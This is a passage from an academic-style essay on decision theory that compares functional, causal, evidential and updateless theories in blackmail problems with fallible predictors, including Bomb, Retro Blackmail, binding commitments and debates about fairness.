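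This makes the abrupt change easier to accept, at least when it comes from the agent's uncertainty about how the predictor works. Her recommended choice changes at 99.9%, where paying and refusing have the same expected cost, so a small mistake about the predictor costs her little. But this doesn't answer MacAskill's question about what it *is* for a prediction to follow someone's procedure.

### Risk and unknown rates

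All these calculations treat a 0.09% chance of losing $1,000,000 as being as bad as losing $900 for certain. Yudkowsky and Soares can do this because their dollars stand for how much the agent cares about an outcome. With real money, many people would rather lose $1,000 for certain than run a small risk of ruin, which is why they buy insurance. If losing the million would be 2,000 times as bad for the victim as losing $1,000, her threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and at an error rate of 0.09% she does better if she is someone who pays.

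The calculations also cover only a single encounter, as before, and assume that the victim knows the rates, which are hard to estimate precisely enough when the threshold is so low. Suppose she had records of 100,000 refusers who had met the program's blackmailer. An error rate of 0.09% would produce about 90 letters and a rate of 0.11% about 110, but chance would commonly move either count by about ten. For the $1 demand, she would need records of about three million refusers, none of whom got a letter, to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a million.

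A victim who is unsure of *b* can use her average estimate of it, because her expected loss rises in proportion to *b*. If she thinks there is even a 2% chance that the blackmailer is a bungler who writes to one refuser in ten, her estimate of *b* is at least 0.2%. This is twice the program's threshold, so she should be a payer.

Neal raises another doubt about Newcomb's problem that applies here. If a predictor is right about 90% of people, someone with an unusual trait may reasonably suspect that she belongs to the other 10%. She has less reason to suspect this if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. A refuser who gets a letter has particularly good evidence that the blackmailer predicts her badly. Under FDT, she should still use the estimate she would have made without the letter.

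### When the blackmailer profits

Neither of the original papers works out when a fallible blackmailer would make money, but the sum is short. Let *s* be the share of possible victims who are payers. For each person she considers, the blackmailer expects to collect *a* × *s* × *c* from payers and to lose *b* × (1 − *s*) × *D* through refusers, where *D* is the damage to her when her threat is carried out. Acting on her predictions is profitable when

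*a* × *s* × *c* > *b* × (1 − *s*) × *D*

If half of her possible victims are payers and the damage is the same for both sides, *s* and 1 − *s* cancel and *D* equals *L*. The condition for blackmail to be profitable becomes *b* / *a* < *c* / *L*, which is also the condition for refusers to lose less than payers.

This doesn't hold for other populations. For the program, with every payer getting a letter, the limits are:

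| Share of payers | Blackmail is profitable if *b* is below | Refusing is better if *b* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

Suppose 90% of people are payers and *b* is 0.5%. Out of every 1,000 people, the blackmailer collects $1,000 from each of the 900 payers, or $900,000. She also sends an average of 0.5 letters to the 100 refusers, which costs her $500,000 on average, so her expected profit is $400,000. Each payer loses $1,000, while each refuser loses $5,000 on average. A blackmailer can therefore profit even when refusers do worse than payers, and the fact that CDT agents attract blackmail doesn't by itself show that any one of them would be better off refusing.

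When payers are rare, the blackmailer can lose money even if her error rate is low enough for refusers to do better than payers. If only 20% of people are payers and *b* is 0.05%, a refuser expects to lose $500 and a payer $1,000, but the blackmailer loses money and so has no reason to write to anyone.

The blackmailer also has to be very sure of payment before she starts the program. She risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she breaks even only if the victim is at least 99.9% likely to pay. With the virus, the researcher could gain $100 million or lose $150 million, so if she simply maximised her expected money, she would deploy it on anyone more than 60% likely to pay. In the original story she is averse to risk, which makes her less likely to target someone who would refuse.

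All of this depends on the blackmailer having something to lose. If *D* is zero and letters cost nothing to send, she profits as long as anyone pays, so she may as well write to everybody. Then *a* and *b* are both 100%, and refusers lose *L* while payers lose only *c*. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until she pays, is close to this. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) models it as a lottery in which the attacker profits on average if the chance of payment times the ransom exceeds the cost of an attack. A refusal adds nothing to that cost. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also describes an extortionist who uses ransomware, but it adds penalties for being refused, such as police attention, to give the extortionist a reason to leave refusers alone.

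Refusers also protect other people by making blackmail less profitable, a benefit the individual calculations leave out. In the population with 90% payers and an error rate of 0.5%, blackmail stops being profitable once the share of payers falls below five sixths, or about 83%. A CDT agent has no reason to count this benefit, even when choosing her disposition in advance, because one more refuser barely changes the share.

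An FDT agent might have a reason to refuse. If a tenth of all possible victims are payers who run the same procedure as she does, then according to FDT she is choosing for all of them. If that procedure refuses, the share of payers drops to 80%, and a blackmailer who knows this stops blackmailing people. FDT would then recommend refusing at an error rate five times the ordinary threshold, provided that the blackmailer knows the share and the other victims' procedures are the same as hers.

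## A letter that reaches someone who would refuse

If the blackmailer predicts reliably enough, refusers lose less on average than payers. But that average includes the few refusers who get a letter by mistake. Under FDT, they should still refuse and suffer the full damage. Several critics consider this sufficient reason to reject FDT.

### One dollar or ruin

In Schwarz's example in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a single payment of only $1 saves the victim from ruin. The blackmailer can err, so someone who would refuse can still receive a letter. The victim also knows that she will never face anything similar again, so refusing cannot deter future blackmailers.

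Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000, that every payer gets a letter and loses $1, and that one refuser in ten million gets a letter and is ruined. FDT then recommends refusing, because ten million refusers would lose $1 million in total, while ten million payers would lose $10 million. However, one person would bear the refusers' entire loss.

A person who would refuse but gets the letter anyway has a strong case for paying. Her disposition to refuse could protect her only by influencing the blackmailer's forecast, and the blackmailer made that forecast before sending the letter. Refusing now won't change it. Nobody else will learn of her choice or benefit from it, and refusing will cost her $999,999 more than paying. She can still think that being a refuser was a good bet until the letter came, but avoiding the letter "isn't on the table", as Schwarz puts it.

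She can't deter a good blackmailer by planning to refuse if she would make an exception once a letter arrives. Refusing only matters when a letter arrives, so someone who would make that exception is a payer, and the blackmailer will treat her as one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is why an FDT agent holding the letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT even temporarily. She would expect a procedure that switched at that point to attract more blackmail. Schwarz could accept all of this and still say that paying leaves her $999,999 better off than refusing, even if it shows that she was a payer all along.

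Yudkowsky and Soares admit that refusing after the letter has arrived is an odd conclusion, and that enough oddness might be a sign that FDT will fail some test nobody has thought of yet. They reject the charge that an FDT agent is deluded about what she controls, because a CDT agent in a deterministic world also chooses by imagining acts she can't take. That seems a fair answer, but the case for paying depends only on the letter having arrived, not on any theory of control.

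### Bomb

MacAskill gives a more extreme case, which he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the predictor expected her to take the right one. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note saying that the prediction was "right", so the bomb is in the left box. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

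Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take the left box, even though it contains the bomb, because if her procedure outputs "left", the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there is no bomb and she saves $100. The same comparison of average losses as before favours the left box unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

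MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should take the act that brings her the most. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything she observes by saying that this depends on what counts as her evidence, and that a similar rule for near-certainty would do just as well. Refusing to pay Schwarz's $1 also breaks the rule, since the victim knows what she will lose with each choice.

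In the blackmail case, one can picture millions of people who refuse and keep their dollar while one is ruined. In Bomb, the agent is the last person in the universe, so the average is over what might have happened to one person. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) notes that FDT's defenders sometimes describe her as helping a vast number of other versions of herself, though there is no reason to think that they exist.

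A commenter beneath MacAskill's essay points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken the left box. A real agent who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and her response to a visible bomb had no influence on the prediction. In that version FDT should also recommend paying the $100, so the objection works only if the simulated agent saw a bomb. The blackmail cases don't have this gap, because the blackmailer predicts what the victim will do on receiving a letter.

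Bentham's Bulldog offers a variant in which the painful choice is common. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each person to see whether, thirty years after waking, they would cut off their own leg for no benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time and wakes only the people it expects to do so. If waking is valuable enough, FDT recommends cutting off the leg. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because someone who is already awake gains nothing by it. In Bomb, an FDT agent can say only that she was very unlucky, but here she can reply that almost everyone who would keep their leg is still asleep.

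### Judging the choice before the observation

Demski replies to Bomb that we should judge a choice by its expected value before the agent has observed anything, using the probabilities given in the problem. Someone who would take the left box has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of seeing a bomb there. Demski compares objecting to her choice because she did see one to a gambler complaining about a bet at those odds because it lost. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes a similar comparison, to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded it.

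MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities would make people ignore ordinary evidence. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. If he chose by his earlier opinion, he would have to order avocado. Demski answers that an agent should use the earlier probabilities to judge policies, and that MacAskill's best policy is to order whichever sandwich he turns out to prefer. This answer works because the policy that is best in advance differs from the act that is best on the evidence only in special cases, such as when someone has predicted how the agent would respond to that evidence.

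The comparison with the gambler is less convincing. He can't take back his bet, and the passengers can't get off the plane, but the agent in Bomb can still save herself for $100. A passenger on a falling plane would buy a parachute at that price, even if boarding had been sensible. FDT's defenders answer that carrying parachutes doesn't make planes crash, whereas being willing to pay the $100 leads the predictor to plant a bomb.

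Demski also proposes that anyone who poses such a problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should then judge the agents by how they do across the whole arrangement, including the chance that they never end up in the awkward position. A causal decision theorist has no reason to accept this. Schwarz holds that how someone came to face a choice generally has no bearing on what she should do now.

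### Is the victim real?

A commenter known as dxu gives another defense of refusal, which a reader put to Schwarz beneath *On Functional Decision Theory*. The story never explains why the victim has a letter, so she might be the real victim or a hypothetical one whose response the blackmailer is working out before deciding whether to write. On this argument, her choice settles which she is, and if she pays, she is almost certainly real. If she refuses, she is very probably hypothetical, and her refusal spares the real victim from getting a letter.

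Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He thinks he understands what dxu means but finds no argument that it should matter to rational choice.

We can make dxu's suggestion literal by supposing, as Neal does for near-perfect predictors in Newcomb's problem, that the blackmailer runs a conscious simulation of the victim. Under CDT, the victim would then consider the chance that she is the simulation and that her refusal would prevent a letter. But this doesn't help much here. If she expects the real victim to pay, refusing as the simulation would save that victim only $1, while refusing as the real victim would cost an extra $999,999. Under CDT, she should refuse only if she is more than 99.9999% sure that she is the simulation.

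She would also have to care about the real victim. Bentham's Bulldog says that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care, and that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The commenter who asked what the simulated agent saw in Bomb grants the first point. A purely selfish agent would reason that if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist once she chooses, so she should choose as if she were real.

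If nobody is conscious inside the forecast, the victim knows that she isn't in it. The rest of dxu's argument is then much the same as Demski's, that the victim's response to a letter matters in a calculation made before any letter exists.

### Three ways to keep score

Yudkowsky and Soares say repeatedly that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. In the $1 case, whether they do depends on which losses one compares:

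| | Payer | Refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Loss once she has the letter | $1 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss per encounter | $1 | $0.10 |

Schwarz concedes the second row. He says selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is an adequate test of a decision theory. He would rather compare how the theories do in many different problems, ignoring how people came to face them. On that test, payers and refusers face the same letters, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better. He adds that he can't prove his test is better.

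Neither test is neutral between CDT and FDT. If we give everyone the same letter, we hold fixed what the victim's act can't affect, as CDT does when it evaluates acts. Averaging over encounters instead lets the letters vary with the victim's disposition, as FDT does.

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several measures of how well an agent does without saying so. They sometimes mean what she earns over her life, sometimes her average if she met the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes what she would get in situations other than her actual one. He thinks they mostly want the best procedure to follow, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. He compares this with chess, where checkmate wins the game, but players do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early.

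Which procedure is best also depends on the world. FDT would be a poor choice where people burned its followers at the stake, and MacAskill notes that real people follow rough rules of thumb because nobody could do the calculations for any of these theories all day. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that parents would be delighted to learn that their daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if they had to hide the textbooks containing the correct theory from her. MacAskill replies that whether parents would be delighted depends on what she was going to face. If he knew what was in the opaque box and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT.

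Demski thinks CDT agents choosing a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own, whereas FDT agents would keep theirs. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues instead that in some simple games, an FDT agent who knew what was coming would switch to updateless decision theory, a closely related theory that doesn't update on observations when evaluating choices. According to a later note on the post, this applies to FDT as the original paper formulates it, but not necessarily to the version its authors prefer.

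Schwarz would instead build a successful agent by changing what she wants. A proud victim who would rather see both herself and the blackmailer ruined than submit will refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. But in the $1 case, her pride would have to be worth more than $999,999 to her.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The claim that FDT agents do better belongs to an older dispute. One-boxers used to taunt two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart, and the philosopher David Lewis made "Why ain'cha rich?" the title of a 1981 paper. One could ask the same question of CDT agents who keep paying blackmailers. The argument goes that if a theory's followers predictably end up poorer than followers of its rival, something must be wrong with the theory.

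Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes two versions of this argument. The first assumes that a rational choice is one with the highest expected return, given that one makes it. This is EDT's rule, so a causal decision theorist needn't accept it. On the second, the best explanation for why one-boxers are richer is that they choose rationally.

Wells answers the second version with a case called Bluecomb. It resembles Newcomb's problem, but the million goes to people a reliable observer judges to have blue eyes. Every month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box and makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000. Blue gets far richer despite leaving $1,000 behind each time, and Green could not have done any better. Wells says Newcomb's predictor likewise gives some people better opportunities than others, for example by scanning their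 brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have.

The same defence applies to blackmail. People who pay are poorer because they receive letters, and a letter leaves them with only bad options. Among people who have received a letter, those who pay lose less than those who refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can construct a problem to reward any foolish rule, even "choose the act that comes first in the alphabet". But we already know the alphabetical rule is foolish, because it does badly almost everywhere else. Saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality assumes that taking one box is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They also stress that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides, so she can get the million just by predictably taking one box.

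This differs from Bluecomb, since nobody can acquire blue eyes by deciding to. The difference helps only before the forecast, when an agent can still become someone who refuses blackmail. Once she has a letter, she can't change the forecast any more than she can change the colour of her eyes.

Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, raises another objection to the appeal to unequal opportunities. In Frankfurt cases, a person does something by her own choice, but someone else was ready to make her do it if she had been about to choose differently. Philosophers disagree over whether she could have done otherwise. According to Ahmed, anyone who uses the opportunity defence has to say that certain opportunities are available in these cases, which commits them to a position in this dispute about free will.

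### Fair problems

No decision theory can do best in every problem, because someone can always punish people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes problems in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to followers of EDT, or to people who would take both boxes in some other problem. Newcomb's problem and the blackmail letter count as fair. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

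Schwarz replies that whether FDT does best in fair problems depends on what "depends" means in the definition of fairness. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often beat FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because what the agent gets depends partly on what is already in the opaque box. Similarly, a blackmail victim's loss depends on whether she has received a letter. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.

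Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out another difficulty with the definition, a technical one. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent is always punished, while others may escape. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet it seems unfair to her. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who faces a copy of himself, but they don't know how to swap the copies in general.

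Demski agrees that the paper "dropped the ball" on fairness and proposes a more precise setting, a one-player game drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. In such a tree, one can calculate the best policy from the starting point, and nobody can punish the player for her theory because the tree has no way to represent which theory she uses. This makes fairness exact, but the test isn't neutral, because it scores policies from the starting point and so can't be lost by a theory that chooses the best policy from there.

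Schwarz thinks FDT agents do worse in a case he calls Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he might well never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A CDT agent in his position has no children and is happier. If we call the problem unfair by the definition above, because the son's existence depends on what his father did, it is hard to see why a problem that depends on what a predictor did should be fair.

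### Cases where EDT's followers end up poorer

Defenders of CDT have also used the argument from wealth against EDT. In Wells's problem, a fair coin toss determines what is in a box before any predictor gets involved, so everyone has the same opportunities. The box holds either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it.

A predictor then forecasts whether she will pay for the box and sets a light:

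- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", the light is on.
- If it holds the invoice and the forecast is "pay", the light is off.
- Otherwise the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or she can pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, EDT gives these values to her options after she has looked:

| Light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
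|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, for example, paying is evidence that the forecast was "pay", and with that forecast the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. So an EDT agent will pay for the box whatever the light shows, which loses $2,000 on average. Because she knows this in advance, she prefers to pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

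An EDT agent who could bind herself to look and then take the box for free would do just as well as a CDT agent. Wells replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either, and they still do better than EDT agents.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that the example works. He derives four possible decision problems from it, argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each, and describes another case in which CDT agents do worse with the same opportunities. One complaint is that the two agents are in different positions at the first stage because they expect to choose differently at the second. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where one agent expects a full box and the other an empty one. If this difference makes the comparison unfair, it also makes the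 original taunt unfair.

Weatherson also gives an example that avoids the complaint. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and plays Up or Down. A demon who has accurately predicted her plan, but hasn't seen the coin, watches her move and guesses how the coin landed. If her move tells the demon nothing, it guesses at random. She receives:

| Coin | Move | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
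|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone should play Up. On tails, an EDT agent reasons that if she plays Up, the demon will have foreseen that she always plays Up, so it will guess at random and she can expect 34. If she plays Down, the demon will work out that the coin landed tails, and she will get 44. She therefore plays Down, but this also lets the demon recognise heads, where she gets 40 instead of a chance at 400, so she averages 42. Causal decision theorists disagree about what to do on tails, but the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up, so its followers always play Up and average 127.

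Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the 400 were replaced by a number below 60, followers of EDT would do better than followers of Gallow's theory, although that number doesn't affect what either theory recommends on tails. The argument from wealth therefore favours different theories in different problems, and a defender of EDT can't use it only in the problems where it favours EDT.

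Neither example counts against FDT in the same way. An agent who chose the best policy in advance would take Wells's box for free and always play Up in Weatherson's game, so she would do as well as the CDT agents. Weatherson leaves open whether theories like FDT may use the argument from wealth. But he thinks there are separate arguments against them, especially when a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake, as it has when a refuser receives a letter.

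### What both sides accept

Much of the disagreement is about what to conclude from facts that neither side disputes:

- If the blackmailer is accurate enough and her forecast responds to the victim's disposition, refusers lose less on average.
- Someone who can choose her disposition before the forecast should then choose to be a refuser.
- A victim who already has the letter will lose less if she pays.
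- No theory does best in every possible environment.

MacAskill thinks we can accept both the second and the third point by applying CDT to everything we might want to evaluate. Paying is then the right act, and being a refuser is the right disposition. Demski replies that FDT is appealing because it doesn't separate the two, since the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should select the best acts. Under FDT, the victim who has received the letter therefore refuses to pay, losing $1,000,000 to save $1. Schwarz still thinks she should pay, but he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

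## A blackmailer who has the agent's original source code

A victim who follows CDT can often avoid blackmail by making a binding commitment to refuse before the blackmailer makes her forecast. The commitment is worth *a* × *c* − *b* × *L* to the victim, or $1,000 against a perfect predictor who has the program. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent would also pay for such a commitment.

### What binding takes

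A firm resolution to refuse isn't enough. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of "binding oneself": having the willpower to carry out any plan one makes, and having an extra option, an act available now that leads to the same result as following the plan would.

Willpower doesn't help a CDT agent, because a plan that agrees with CDT changes nothing, and she can't carry out one that conflicts with CDT and still be a CDT agent. If she has only resolved to refuse, she will pay when the letter comes, because she will compare paying $1,000 with losing $1,000,000.

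So she needs the extra option, or something close to it. Suppose she deposits money with a lawyer, who will give it all away if she ever pays a blackmailer. If the deposit is more than $999,000, paying would cost her over $1,000,000 altogether, so she would refuse even under CDT. A perfect predictor who knew about the deposit would never write to her, so she would never lose it.

### Why CDT advises against its own later use

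Here CDT recommends that the victim make sure she won't do what CDT will later recommend. Soares and Fallenstein call the theory "unstable under reflection" for this reason, and illustrate this with a game between an agent and its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before it is copied will make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it will have the same goals but will leave itself unchanged and defect, because changing itself will no longer change the copy.

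Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending if the strategy its followers carry out is among those the rule itself rates best. Failing this test is not always a defect in the rule. Someone who expects to forget what she knows, to want different things later, or to stray from the rule has good reason not to leave a later decision to herself. But the blackmail victim wants to stop herself from paying even though she will remember everything, will still care about the same money, and is sure that she will follow CDT.

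According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce hold that rational choice can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. They also object that commitments are a burdensome and impractical remedy, since the agent has to foresee the problem.

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend CDT differently. If a theory leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, they argue, the disaster shows how useful binding is and doesn't count against the theory. Meacham rejects this because an agent who can bind herself has more options, and so faces a different decision problem. The defence therefore amounts to saying that a CDT agent would have been all right in some other situation.

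Meacham also points out that binding can come too late. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the forecast before the agent was born, a CDT agent cannot influence it even if she can bind herself. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case with the same feature, which they call Retro Blackmail. The virus, the demand of $100 million and the damage of $150 million to each side are as before. The difference is in what the researcher reads:

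1. The researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code.
2. The agent knows this, and it gets a chance to change itself into a refuser.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will make the change, and so whether it will pay.
4. She deploys the virus only if she is confident that it will.

The researcher doesn't blackmail an agent that would make the change at step 2, because she can see from its original code that it would turn itself into one that refuses to pay.

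A CDT agent doesn't make the change. Its own choice and the researcher's forecast both follow from the original code, but neither causes the other, so the "do" operation leaves the forecast as it was. The agent therefore treats the decision of the copy in the researcher's hands as something already settled, and works out its losses in each case:

| | The copy would become a refuser | The copy would stay a payer |
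|---|---|---|
| The agent becomes a refuser | $0 | $150 million |
| The agent stays a payer | $0 | $100 million |

If the copy would become a refuser, no virus comes and the agent's own decision makes no difference. If the copy would stay a payer, the virus comes whatever the agent decides, and the agent saves $50 million by being willing to pay. Staying a payer is never worse and sometimes better, so the agent does not become a refuser.

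The agent would even pay to avoid the change. If it gives probability *q* to the copy staying a payer, avoiding the change is worth *q* × $50 million to it. Soares and Fallenstein mention in a footnote that *q* could consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million to remain a payer. It would then hand over $100 million, losing $149 million in total instead of the $150 million it would expect to lose as a refuser. An agent whose original code led it to accept the change would have lost nothing.

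The agent has good reason to be so sure about the copy, since it knows that the copy follows CDT and will reason as it does. But it uses this knowledge only to predict the copy, and the prediction makes becoming a refuser look worse. It would be indifferent only if it were completely certain that the copy would become a refuser.

Once the blackmailer relies on an old copy, nothing the agent does now affects its chance of being a target, so *a* and *b* both equal *r*. A commitment to refuse is then worth *r* × (*c* − *L*), which is negative whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. Suppose the blackmailer with the program relied only on a perfect scan of her victim's brain from last year. A CDT victim who was certain to get a letter would pay up to $999,000 to avoid committing to refuse, though before the scan she would have paid $1,000 to make that commitment.

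This depends on the researcher using only the old code. If she also inspected the agent's current code, the change would affect her forecast, and CDT would recommend it. Acting sooner doesn't help the agent, because nothing it does can alter the code it started with. Soares and Fallenstein say that it would decline the change even before the researcher had obtained the code, provided it expected her to work from the original version.

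Soares and Fallenstein use the case to argue that programmers shouldn't rely on an intelligent system to correct its own decision theory. A CDT system that can rewrite itself will adopt a rule that handles predictions made from then on, but the rule will still do badly against predictions based on anything earlier. People who discuss these theories online call this rule "son of CDT". The programmers could do better because they choose the original code, and under CDT, their best choice is to write an agent that refuses to pay.

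### Choosing a policy and counting the copy

Soares and Fallenstein propose two changes to CDT, and Retro Blackmail shows why one of them isn't enough.

One change is to have the agent choose a whole policy before it takes account of its observations. This is enough to make it refuse to pay in the original virus case. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent loses nothing by choosing this way, because "do whatever is best given what I observe" is itself one of the policies it can pick. An agent that always conditions on its observations can't imitate one that chooses a policy first.

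This change fails in Retro Blackmail because the agent still compares policies by their causal effects, and its present policy has no effect on a forecast made from the original code. If the probability of the virus is *r* under either policy, a policy of paying has an expected cost of *r* × $100 million and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of *r* × $150 million, so the agent chooses to pay.

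The other change is to have the agent assume that the copy, facing the same question, will make the same choice it does. If the agent accepts the modification, so does the copy, the researcher predicts that the agent will refuse to pay, and no virus comes. If the agent declines, it loses $100 million. This is enough in Retro Blackmail, where the agent has a chance to act before any virus is out. An agent that gets no such chance takes the virus as given and still finds it cheaper to pay, however closely the copy's choices follow its own.

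| How the agent chooses | Virus case, no chance to change | Retro Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| By act, causal effects only | Pays | Declines the change and pays |
| By policy, causal effects only | Refuses | Pays |
| By act, copy's choice tied to its own | Pays | Accepts the change and is safe |
| By policy, copy's choice tied to its own | Refuses | Refuses |

### Updateless decision theory

The bottom row is roughly the theory that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, put forward in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) and that others later named updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and has to return an output. The program should consider what would follow from each possible output. Every process that runs the program on that input would receive the chosen output, and so would every process that runs a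 different program which always gives the same answers. The program traces these consequences through its description of the world and picks the output with the best expected result.

Dai's program refuses in the virus case for the same reason an FDT agent does. In Retro Blackmail, the copy and the agent are the same program deciding whether to change itself, so a single output determines what both do.

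Dai uses a case called counterfactual mugging to show one consequence of choosing without updating. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is reliable, an agent that starts with $100 and would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse ends up with $100 either way. Dai's program therefore pays even after seeing heads, when paying can no longer gain it anything, by the same reasoning that makes it refuse a blackmailer.

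Dai leaves the problem of counterpossibles open and assumes that the program has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that determines what would follow from each output. FDT, which grew out of the same discussions, also leaves the problem open.

Meacham reached a similar theory from the philosophical debate about binding, with no programs in it. *Cohesive decision theory*, as Meacham calls it, tells an agent to choose the act that she would have wanted to bind herself to. She ranks complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, by

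CoEU(strategy) = the sum, over all possible worlds *w*, of *ic*(*w* : strategy) × *iu*(*w*)

Here *iu* is how much she initially valued each world, and *ic* is how likely she initially thought that world would be if she followed the strategy. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present problem. This doesn't require an earlier plan, foresight or unusual willpower.

Meacham argues that the agent can rely on her initial beliefs without ignoring what she has learned since, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of knowledge. What she learns determines which part of the strategy applies, but it doesn't change the ranking. Meacham suggests that *ic* could be the opinions she ought to have if she had no evidence, rather than her actual first opinions, which would be an arbitrary place to start.

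The formula has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how we read the supposition. An agent using either version would refuse in the virus case, but the two versions recommend different choices in Retro Blackmail. In the evidential version, the agent's strategy is evidence of what the copy will do, so refusing looks best. In the causal version, the agent pays, as it does when it uses CDT to choose policies, because its strategy doesn't affect the copy's choice. Meacham's theory therefore repairs the treatment of observations but doesn't by itself settle how to treat copies.

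It also has an awkward consequence, which Meacham acknowledges. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so by the theory she should go, even though she doesn't expect to stay sober. Similarly, refusing blackmailers may be an excellent strategy for someone who keeps to it, but it could ruin someone who refuses until the final hour, then tries to pay and can't raise the money in time.

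### Refusal as a standing commitment

If refusing appeals to us because we would have wanted to commit to it, perhaps it doesn't need a new theory of rational choice. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, Schmied (2026) proposes that people make one standing commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while a separate "commitment theory" would study when people should force their later selves to be irrational.

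In Schmied's example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to release embarrassing information unless the victim pays $100, and the predictor loses a little by making the threat. Everyone agrees that it would be good to have committed to refusing, so the victim's standing commitment covers the case. She refuses because she is keeping that commitment, and she needn't believe that she is choosing for the predictor's model of her or that refusing is the rational act. Schmied says the proposal gives the same practical advice as FDT and offers it as a more palatable way to present that advice, but doubts that it can avoid the deeper questions in the end.

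Whether anyone can make this commitment depends partly on psychology. Schmied compares it to deciding at night to get up early, which often works. It also often fails, and the temptation to give in is much greater when a blackmail letter threatens a loss of $1,000,000 than the temptation to stay in bed.

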